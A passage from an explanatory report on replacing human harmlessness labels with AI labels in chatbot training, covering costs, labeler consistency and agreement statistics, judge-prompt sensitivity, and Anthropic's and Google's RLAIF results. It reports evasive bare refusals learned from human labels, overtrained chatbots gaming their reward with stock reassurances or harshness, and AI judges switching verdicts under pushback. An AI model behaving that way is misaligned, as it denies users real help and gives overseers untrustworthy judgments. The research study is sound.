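| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | $42 |

Labeling with the best available model costs about a third of the 2023 price, and labeling with the smallest model costs about 1/250 of it.

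Epoch AI's measurements suggest that such falls are typical. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question. Estimates depend heavily on what researchers measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites rates from about threefold a year, for one mathematics competition, to a thousandfold.

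None of Epoch AI's five tests involves judging harm, so the 13-fold rate may not apply to harmlessness labels. The smallest model may also judge poorly, as the smallest grader in Mu and colleagues' study did.

The costs in the table are also based on a labeler that writes only 61 tokens of reasoning, and current models often write far more. If Astra wrote 1,000 tokens before each verdict, a label would cost 9.3 cents, more than a GPT-4 label cost in 2023. A developer that spends its savings from falling prices on longer reasoning may therefore pay about as much as before.

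### What developers now pay people for

The price of simple human labeling has fallen much less, if at all. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from 2026, gives $12 to $25 an hour for simple AI-training tasks. At the pace of the Kenyan contracts, that comes to between $0.43 and $3.21 a label, before any middleman's share. Advertised rates can overstate what people earn, and some data labelers in the same report described pay as low as three euros an hour.

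Most of the growth has been in expert work. Dagens PS reports that average pay at Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, is $111 an hour, and that doctors are offered up to $250. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At Mercor's average rate and the Kenyan pace, a label would cost between $4 and $14, which developers have little reason to pay when a cheap model makes the same judgment equally well.

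*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a move away from having thousands of workers score chatbot answers. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria for good work in their fields. In one Mercor project, hundreds of people invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and then listed everything that made it ideal. Each task took hours. An AI judge can apply such a list to any number of later answers, so the developer pays for the human judgment only once.

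In China, demand has likewise shifted from labels to tasks, simulated environments for training models, and automatic checkers, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A single record of a person's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a piece of office work for about 10,000. But buyers now calculate the return on what they buy, train models with and without a dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor.

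Citing a financial document, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Model developers therefore paid this one supplier about $560 million in six months, more than 4,500 times the hypothetical $122,000 cost of human labels in *Constitutional AI*.

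These figures are one supplier's revenue from work in law, medicine, programming and many other fields, so they don't show how much any developer spends on harmlessness. But they make it hard to argue that developers gave up human harmlessness labels because they couldn't afford human judgment, since developers still buy a great deal of it where they think a model can't yet replace it.

### What has to be redone when a rule changes

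Suppose a developer decides that a chatbot should no longer refuse questions about a risky but legal activity. If people made the labels, the developer has to rewrite the instructions, explain them to the annotators and check that they have understood. Someone also has to reread the old pairs of answers to see whether the new rule would reverse their labels, because each label records which answer the annotator chose but not why.

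To change a rule with an AI labeler, the developer edits the written principle and reruns the labeler on the same pairs of responses. Whether the labels come from people or an AI, the developer must then train a new preference model and retrain the chatbot with reinforcement learning, which in *Constitutional AI* used more than 1.2 million prompts. An AI labeler saves time on the labeling but not on these later steps.

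Anthropic's researchers changed their instructions to crowdworkers within a single project. For the final tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer refusals that gave a reason. But the chatbots they trained on human labels, as a comparison for the new method, had learned from judgments made under the older instructions. Those instructions had probably favored evasion.

Relabeling the 44,000 comparisons would have cost about $29,000 at Google's price, which Anthropic could easily have paid. The company would also have had to organize the work with different people, since it had moved from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to Surge AI for its tests.

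Chatbots trained too much on AI labels became harsh toward users or added stock reassurances to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to steer the labeler away from overreactive and accusatory answers, and the chatbots seemed to improve. The researchers judged this by reading the output and did not measure it, so there is better evidence that the principles were easy to change than that the change worked.

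A developer with human annotators can reduce relabeling by searching the dataset for the prompts a new rule affects and having people relabel only those. This works well for a narrow rule, such as one about which crisis line to mention, but badly for a rule like Anthropic's preference for explanations, which affects almost every refusal.

### How long labeling takes

The pace of work under the Kenyan contracts gives a rough estimate of how long human labeling would take. At 250 comparisons a shift, 182,831 comparisons would take about 730 shifts, and at 70 a shift about 2,600. A team of three dozen, the size of Sama's, would need between four and fifteen working weeks. This assumes that comparing two answers takes as long as classifying one passage. An AI labeler can judge many pairs at once, so its speed depends mainly on how many copies of the model the developer runs.

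Human labeling can also be quicker than the estimate suggests. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic ran weekly rounds of helpfulness comparisons, but it had a standing group of annotators, modest batches and settled instructions. Labeling is slow when a new rule needs a new workforce. Li and colleagues name shorter annotation cycles as an advantage of AI labels, but they do not say how much shorter the cycles are.

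Quick, cheap labels also let a developer test a rule before adopting it. The developer could have an AI labeler judge 1,000 pairs under ten different wordings of a principle and see which labels changed. The 10,000 labels would cost about $45 at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, or $6,700 from human annotators at Google's rate. Annotators who judged the same pairs under every wording would also have trouble forgetting one before applying the next.

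### Labels that go stale

Labels can become less useful even when the rules stay the same, because the chatbot's answers change during training. If its early answers were mostly blunt refusals and blunt compliance, the labels provide little information about the partial, heavily qualified answers it may produce later. Developers usually deal with this by periodically labeling new answers and retraining the preference model, which Lee and colleagues call time-consuming even when an AI does the labeling.

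AI labeling saves more money with each round. Five rounds of 182,831 comparisons each would cost about $612,000 at the human price, $55,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price and $4,200 at Sol's. Time is probably the tighter limit, because a team that needs a month for each round can't keep up with a chatbot that changes every week.

Scoring every answer during training, as direct RLAIF does, removes the intervals altogether, but it would be close to impossible with people. Lee and colleagues trained their chatbots on batches of 128 answers and went through the prompts eight times. A dataset of 40,000 prompts would therefore produce 320,000 answers in 2,500 batches, and the chatbot can't move on to the next batch until it has scores for the last one. At the fastest Kenyan pace, a passage took a little over two minutes, so a developer would need 128 people reading in parallel for 90 hours without a break,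 each waiting for the slowest of the others before starting the next answer.

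## Whether AI labels are more consistent than human ones

One common argument for AI labelers, which OpenAI made in its 2023 post on content moderation, is that they label more consistently than people. The evidence for this is mixed. A developer can set an AI labeler to give almost the same label whenever it receives exactly the same text, but rewording the instructions can change many of its labels. A consistent labeler may also make the same mistake every time.

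### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

An annotator who labels a chatbot's advice on fasting harmless one week and labels the same advice harmful the next is inconsistent. If two annotators label the advice differently, they lack agreement, even if each would give the same label every time. A label is accurate if it is right. There is no definitive set of correct labels for harm, so researchers usually measure accuracy against a standard they have more reason to trust, such as labels from experts or labels on which several people all agreed.

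A labeler that calls every answer harmless is perfectly consistent. Two such labelers agree perfectly, and both miss every harmful answer.

Raw agreement can therefore mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because labelers will often match by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labelers agree. The chance level, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned each label at their usual rate without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

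As an invented example, two annotators read the same 100 answers. Each marks five as harmful, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on that answer and on the 91 that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.92. By chance, both would say "harmful" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and "harmless" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, which makes $p_e$ 0.905:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

These annotators did little better than chance at finding the same harmful answers, even though they agreed on 92% of labels. Kappa also has a weakness, because a few items can change it a lot when one label is rare. If the two lists had three answers in common instead of one, raw agreement would rise only to 96%, but kappa would rise to 0.58. It is safest to look at both figures.

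The correction for chance agreement is simpler when labelers compare two answers. If the answers appear in random order, labelers should choose each position about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.5.

### How often people agree about harm

Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the crowdworkers' comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.26. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. In OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons, for example, people agreed 73% to 77% of the time.

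The 63% covers helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, not harm labels alone. The researchers also suspected that their sample was unusually hard, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the rest of the test data.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found much higher agreement in *RMB*, a benchmark for preference models. Their annotators, all university students, agreed more often about harmlessness (86% of the time, a kappa of about 0.72) than about helpfulness (70% of the time, a kappa of about 0.40).

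The students had far more guidance than Anthropic's crowdworkers, who received no definition of harm. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus listed features that a good answer to each prompt should have, and the students chose the five they considered most important before comparing the answers. This probably raised agreement, but it could also have led the students to make the same mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people check AI suggestions, warns that agreement can overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same suggested label. The warning applies only partly here, since the students saw lists of features rather than suggested labels.

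GPT-4's harmlessness labels matched the students' 78.0% of the time, less often than the students matched one another. On a separate set of pairs where three annotators had all made the same choice, GPT-4 matched them 97.57% of the time. GPT-4 therefore seems to disagree with people mostly on pairs that people also disagree about. The result also depended on the prompt. When GPT-4 scored answers without first listing the features of a good one, it matched the unanimous choices only 85.64% of the time.

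### How steady one person's judgments are

People who rate the same item inconsistently can't reliably agree with one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this inconsistency in two existing datasets in which the same person had rated identical or similar items.

In the PluriHarms study, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts included three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. Annotators usually rated both prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% of the time the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

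The other dataset, PRISM, includes exchanges that the same person rated more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which these ratings differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as involving content so bland that the person probably had no real preference to report.

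The same thing can happen when an annotator has to choose the less harmful of two harmless answers. Lee and colleagues found so many equally safe answers in their harmlessness test that they had people rate each answer separately. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, which would have removed some of these forced choices from its data, but only where annotators reported having no strong view.

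In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, so averaging everyone's ratings would not cancel out the inconsistency. The less consistent half rated harm 13.19 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. A developer couldn't have screened these annotators out in advance by background, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

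Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent. The result also does not show that the consistent annotators were right, since they may only have been stricter.

How leniency affects harmlessness labels depends on the kind of label. An annotator who rates every answer 13 points too low still puts two answers in the same order, so uniform leniency would not change a comparison. With yes-or-no labels on single answers, a lenient annotator labels more harmful answers as harmless, and averaging over many annotators carries that leniency into the training data.

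### Choice blindness in people and AI judges

Psychologists use choice-blindness experiments to test how firmly people hold a choice. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice, but the experimenters sometimes showed them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the test to preference labeling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's published dataset, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. After half of the choices, a page showed the selected answer by itself and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the person's choice. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One of them had chosen an answer that explained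 why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which was factually wrong, this participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants who missed a swap had already made their choices, and a developer would have recorded those choices correctly, so missing a swap doesn't make a label wrong. Some may have noticed a swap without mentioning it, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. But the experiment casts doubt on using written reasons to check labels, because people readily defended answers they had rejected. Participants' choices matched the original labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, about six points better than chance, which is more direct evidence that labels are inconsistent.

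Wu gave a similar test to 15 AI models, using 200 pairs. Each model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then replied as though the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

The models did far better than the people, but they had an easier test. Their earlier choice and reasons were still in the text they were processing, while the people had to rely on memory. When Wu had the models state a choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted them significantly more often, but six still almost never did.

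Nearly all the models gave in when Wu openly disagreed with them. In this version, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of switching was 91.4% among the 13 models that received this version as designed. Ordinary labeling prompts don't include this kind of challenge, so the weakness may never appear in a training dataset. It could appear if a developer added a review step in which a person or a second model challenged the first verdict, or if the prompt hinted at the expected label.

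### Changing the order or repeating the question

In an early measurement of AI harmlessness labels, those from Google's PaLM 2 matched the human labels in Anthropic's dataset between 69.2% and 72.1% of the time, depending on the prompt. The human labels were hard to predict even for a preference model that Lee and colleagues trained on them, which predicted new ones correctly 72.1% of the time. PaLM 2 reached the same figure with only two worked examples in its prompt, although it was much larger than the preference model.

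Researchers can test for position bias by showing the labeler the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. A labeler that picks the same position both times has preferred a different answer each time. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest version of PaLM 2 did this for 18% of pairs, the middle version for 21% and the smallest for 56%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the smallest model was less consistent than chance. When the smallest model picked the same position twice, it almost always chose the second summary, whereas the largest usually chose the first.

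Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from the two orders, which removes the bias but doesn't show which answer is better when the labeler's choice depends only on order. If a labeler gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever answer comes first, for example, each answer receives 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, for an average of 0.5. Many of the smallest PaLM 2's labels would have been close to 0.5. Its labels matched human preferences on summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest model.

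Repeating the question did not help either. Averaging 16 of the largest model's verdicts lowered its agreement with people, and averaging only 4 gave results within 0.4 points of the 16-verdict average. More samples bring the average closer to the model's typical verdict, so averaging helps only if that verdict is right.

Repeated verdicts can still help identify which pairs are hard. Zhou and colleagues had two AI models judge each pair ten times and measured how often the verdicts matched. Human annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time on the pairs where the models were least consistent, and 79% of the time where the models were most consistent. A developer could use the models' consistency to decide which pairs to send to people, although Zhou and colleagues did not improve their benchmark by giving more weight to pairs the models judged consistently.

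### Rewording the instructions or the answer

More recent tests have looked at the wording of the AI judge's prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts, all based on the same definition of harm, for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge used each prompt to classify six chatbots' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Zhang set the judge's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output.

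The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Some prompts had the judge go through an answer claim by claim, and some gave it the role of an expert, but ordinary rephrasing affected the results more than either of these choices. Two prompts used the same method, but the one that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced a harmful rate of 33.3%, while the one that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" produced 15.3%. Across all pairs of prompts, the average kappa between the judge's labels was 0.62, lower than the agreement among Zhou's students about harm.

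Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total and whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. The rate varied by at most 5.4 points in every other category, and not at all for harassment. Wording therefore mattered much less for the harms people usually worry about with chatbots. Some of the smaller differences were still large relative to the average rate. For chemical and biological requests, the harmful rate averaged 5.5% and varied by 4.3 points.

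Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so could not determine which prompt was most accurate. Zhang also tested verdicts on single answers. A wording that makes the judge stricter about everything would change many of those verdicts but, like a uniformly lenient annotator, might leave most comparisons between two answers unchanged. Anthropic's random choice of principles also somewhat limits the effect of wording, because no single wording determines the whole dataset.

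For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini respond to 300 requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. They then translated every exchange into five languages and, using the same instructions throughout, asked six AI judges whether each response was safe. A perfectly consistent judge would give the same verdict in all six languages.

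The table shows how often the judges did so. It also gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can be read much like kappa.

| Judge | Advice and decisions: same verdict | Alpha | Violence and crime: same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
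| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

Command-A's verdicts on advice were almost perfectly consistent across languages before correction for chance, but not after. It called nearly every response safe, so its verdicts were bound to match most of the time, and the few responses it called unsafe in one language were mostly not the ones it called unsafe in another. The judges were generally more reliable on violence and crime. Some of the inconsistency may come from the translations, which the researchers made with Google Translate, but rewriting the English answers about advice also produced safety verdicts with high raw agreement and much lower alpha.

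In both 2026 studies, the judge rated one answer at a time, so neither provides evidence about position bias in current models.

### Why a consistent labeler can still be wrong

The results for advice also show that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, judged every one of them safe in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the same responses unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice in a regulated field. The two judges can't both be right, and GPT-4o mini's perfect consistency is no reason to prefer its verdict.

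A group of inconsistent people can be more accurate than a consistent machine. Suppose five annotators label the same pair of answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, which means that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

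The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. With more annotators, the majority's accuracy would keep rising toward 100%.

Now suppose an AI labeler is right 75% of the time and always makes its mistakes on the same pairs. It is more accurate than any of the five annotators. But if the developer asks it five times, or a thousand, and takes the majority answer, the result is still right 75% of the time, because the labeler gives the same answer on a given pair every time.

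Developers seldom pay five people to label the same pair, and Anthropic's crowdworkers each labeled the pairs in their own conversations. Independent errors can still partly cancel out during training, because a preference model learns from many similar pairs labeled by different people. If annotators mislabel different polite refusals for different reasons, the model can still learn that most of them preferred the refusal. Bai and colleagues found a hint of this when their largest preference model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Errors don't cancel out when a labeler always mislabels the same kind of answer, because the preference model learns the mistake.

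### When annotators make the same mistakes

The calculation for five annotators is too favorable to people, because their errors are not independent. Annotators who read the same vague instructions, come from similar backgrounds or trust the same confident tone will often make the same mistakes.

Suppose five annotators each label 70% of the pairs correctly. Some share of the pairs misleads all five, and their errors on the rest are independent. If that share is a quarter, each annotator must be right on 93.3% of the other pairs, since 0.75 × 0.933 is 0.70.

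| Share of pairs that mislead everybody | Accuracy of each annotator | How often two annotators agree | Accuracy of the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 58.0% | 83.7% |
| 15% | 70% | 75.3% | 81.5% |
| 25% | 70% | 90.7% | 74.8% |

When every annotator misjudges the same quarter of the pairs, the majority vote of five annotators is slightly less accurate than the AI labeler in the earlier example. Hiring more annotators would barely help, because the majority would still get those pairs wrong.

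Further down the table, annotators agree more often, but their majority vote becomes less accurate. A developer who saw two annotators agree 90.7% of the time might conclude that their labels were excellent, when the annotators were only making the same mistakes. The same doubt applies to the 86% agreement in Zhou and colleagues' study. If the students were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would have been right about 92% of the time. If the lists of features misled them in the same way, their accuracy could be much lower. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in values, and in those cases a majority vote does not simply find the right answer.

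Beck and colleagues cite earlier research finding that errors are more systematic when people correct AI suggestions than when they label on their own. A developer that has annotators review AI labels may therefore lose part of the independence that makes a group of annotators useful. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, 2,784 participants checked AI-extracted emissions figures and were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra work. Labeling harm is a different task, but an annotator who can accept a suggested label with one click has the same temptation to leave errors uncorrected.

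Labeling errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs do more damage than errors spread at random. Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained preference models on them. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. When Wu reversed 30% at random, the model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on about 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, disagreement rose to 40%. A real labeler would make fewer errors than this, since even guessing would get half of the close pairs right. But both human and AI labelers are least reliable on close pairs.

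A developer could combine several different models to try to make AI errors more independent. The six judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study disagreed often enough to suggest that they don't all make the same mistakes. But a majority vote would not necessarily have produced more accurate labels. On advice in regulated fields, the other judges would have outvoted Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled the responses unsafe. If Haiku's labels were correct, the majority vote would have been wrong.

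To find a mistake that a labeler always makes, a developer needs labels from another source, such as the small hand-labeled set that OpenAI's researchers used for rule-based rewards. A consistent labeler's mistakes are easier to find and correct. If it always marks answers about medication as harmful, a modest sample will reveal the pattern, and the developer can change the prompt and relabel everything. But rewording the prompt can also change labels that were right, as Zhang found, so the developer has to check the whole sample again after each correction.

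## Evasive answers and the safety of the trained models

Anthropic hoped that AI labels would stop its chatbots from giving evasive answers, and the chatbot it trained on them was almost never evasive. In tests by both Anthropic and Google, people also judged chatbots trained on AI labels less harmful than those trained on human labels. But Anthropic changed the instructions, the training data and the starting model along with the labeler, so its result doesn't show that the AI was the better judge. Google's test better isolated the effect of the labeler but did not measure evasion.

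### How human labels taught the model to evade

A chatbot can earn a good harmlessness score just by recognizing hostile requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that." Bai and colleagues expected this to be easier to learn than helpfulness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict in the preference model. A model trained mainly on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer, and a model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did just as badly at picking the less harmful one. Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved this, but the chatbot could still learn one goal better than the other. In one run, its harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the human data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the middle. The researchers concluded that they had trained it too hard on harmlessness and not hard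 enough on helpfulness.

The developers wanted the chatbot to explain what was wrong with a request, and perhaps talk the person out of it, rather than evade it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator." The chatbot had few examples of this behavior to learn from because the annotators always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer.

The annotators rewarded evasion, but Anthropic had asked them only which answer was more harmful, and a bare refusal harms nobody. An annotator who marked down a refusal for being unhelpful would have been ignoring the instructions. According to a footnote in *Constitutional AI*, asking for the more harmful answer rather than the less harmful one may have added to the problem. Suppose one answer flatly refuses to discuss a burglary, and the other describes the harm burglary does before declining. An annotator may pick the second as more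 harmful because it discusses the crime. Reversing that choice to get the preferred answer then trains the preference model to favor the flat refusal.

People can tell evasive refusals from explained ones when asked to. Once Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer refusals with explanations, its older, evasive chatbot fared worse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that offered explanations and alternatives over bare denials. The problem of evasive answers therefore seems to have come mostly from the instructions given to crowdworkers.

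An AI model also needs the right instructions. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used a language model to write example answers to harmful requests. The model was told to analyze how and why each request was harmful, because such models may otherwise fall back on the stock refusals they learned in safety training. An AI labeler given Anthropic's original instructions might have rewarded evasion too.

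### Anthropic's tests of the finished chatbots

The main chatbots in *Constitutional AI* had 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Crowdworkers talked to two chatbots at a time and compared them, making 8,135 choices for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness.

The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If models A and B have scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, the predicted chance that a crowdworker prefers A's reply is:

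$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

Two models with equal Elo scores are each expected to win 50% of comparisons. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%, and one with a 200-point lead 76%. The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and a gap of 1 between two preference-model scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

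The chatbots trained on AI labels scored higher on harmlessness than equally helpful ones trained on human labels. When the AI labeler reasoned before choosing, the resulting chatbot was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

But a harmlessness Elo score shows only how often crowdworkers chose a model's replies, which depends on what the researchers told them to look for. These crowdworkers followed instructions to prefer explanations, so the chatbot trained on human labels scored lower for evasive answers that had been rewarded under the old instructions.

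This chatbot's harmlessness score even fell late in training, which the researchers attributed to growing evasiveness. A second measure supports their explanation. The researchers used the model that predicts red teamers' ratings to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. On this measure, which had no rule against evasion, the same chatbot became steadily less harmful during training. The chatbots trained on AI labels also became less harmful.

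All the chatbots practiced on the same prompts during reinforcement learning, but their training differed in several other ways.

| | Chatbot trained on human labels | Chatbot trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparisons | About 44,000, by the count from early 2022 | 182,831 |
| Labeler's task | Pick the more harmful answer | Pick the answer that better fits a written principle |
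| Source of the answers compared | Earlier Anthropic models | The chatbot about to go through reinforcement learning |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | A plain language model | A model trained on rewritten answers |

The researchers found that the rewritten answers from the first stage of Constitutional AI were rarely evasive. The chatbot learned from these answers before it was trained on any AI labels, so the rewriting may account for much of the reduction in evasion.

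The AI labels made the chatbot less harmful. After the first stage alone, crowdworkers judged it more harmful than the chatbot trained on human labels, and after the second stage, less harmful. But human labels might have had the same effect if annotators had worked from the written principles. To find out, Anthropic would have needed to have people judge the same pairs under the same principles, then train a second chatbot on those labels from the same starting point.

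### Google's direct comparison

Lee and colleagues came much closer to changing only the labeler. They took more than 40,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published harmlessness data and trained one preference model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2. Both preference models and both chatbots started from the same small model. Human raters then judged each chatbot's answers one at a time as harmless or harmful.

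| Chatbot | Answers rated harmless | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Trained on human labels (RLHF) | 76% | 78% |
| Trained on AI labels (RLAIF) | 88% | 91% |

Training on AI labels instead of human ones halved the share of harmful answers, from 24% to 12%. Because length can influence raters, a correction estimates what the ratings would have been if all three chatbots had written answers of the same average length. The correction relies on a simple statistical model that the researchers called imperfect, but it hardly changed the gap between the two trained chatbots.

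The human labels in this experiment also came from annotators who worked under Anthropic's old instructions. But here evasion should have raised the score of the chatbot trained on them, because a rater who is asked only whether an answer is harmful will judge a bare refusal harmless. Evasiveness therefore can't explain why this chatbot scored 12 points lower. The result also doesn't show whether AI labels reduced evasion, since a chatbot that refused every request would have scored close to 100%.

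The way the researchers chose which version of each chatbot to test may have favored the AI labels. They saved several versions during training and picked one based partly on a language model's judgments and partly on their own reading of a dozen examples. If that model had similar preferences to the AI labeler, it may have been better at picking a good version of the chatbot trained on AI labels than of the one trained on human labels.

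### Why a less accurate preference model gave a safer chatbot

The preference model trained on AI labels produced a safer chatbot than the one trained on human labels, even though it was worse at predicting human choices. Its predictions matched the human label on 69.7% of pairs not used in training, compared with 72.1% for the model trained on human labels.

Lee and colleagues considered the gap in accuracy natural because the human test labels came from the same source as the training labels. A preference model trained on those labels can learn the annotators' mistakes and score higher on the test by repeating them.

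Suppose annotators label 100 test pairs and get 10 wrong, all in the same way. The preference model trained on human labels repeats all 10 mistakes and gets 62 of the other 90 pairs right, so it matches the annotators on 72 pairs but is right on only 62. The one trained on AI labels avoids the 10 mistakes and gets 70 of the other 90 right, so it matches the annotators on 70 pairs and is right on 80.

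Accuracy also counts every pair equally, while reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot toward the answers the preference model scores highest. A preference model that overrates one kind of harmful answer can therefore do more damage than one that gets many close calls wrong. Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal with summaries of Reddit posts. Of two preference models trained on AI labels, the one that matched human choices 77.9% of the time produced a worse chatbot than the one that matched them 74.2% of the time.

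The size of the AI labeler may be another reason. The largest version of PaLM 2 produced the labels and the chatbot was the smallest version, so training on the labels could have passed on some of the larger model's ability to recognize harm. The labeler had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so its labels did not simply reflect an earlier round of RLHF.

Google tested the effect of the labeling model's size only on summaries. People preferred the trained chatbot's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time when a larger model did the labeling, and 68% of the time when a model of the chatbot's own size did. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The result may not apply to labeling for harm, though, because recognizing a dangerous answer can take knowledge that a small model lacks.

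In OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues tried using larger models to grade answers during safety training. Larger graders made the trained chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, while its safety stayed about the same.

### Overtraining

If reinforcement learning goes on too long, a chatbot can learn to earn high scores without giving better answers. *Constitutional AI* calls this "Goodharting," after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When someone asked an overtrained chatbot whether terrorist attacks could be justified, it replied that they never could. Although nothing in the question suggested distress, it then offered to listen if the person was struggling and ended, "You are valid, valued, and cared for." Other overtrained replies were too harsh toward the user.

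Human labels had led to much the same problem. In Anthropic's earlier work, many chatbots trained on them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more ordinary requests for help. With AI labels, rewriting the principles also seemed to help.

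In the Tencent study, Li and colleagues measured how longer training on AI labels affected their chatbot. They had people evaluate it before reinforcement learning and at three points during the training.

| Stage | Answers people found satisfactory | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | – |
| Early | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Late | 54.6% | 54.4% |

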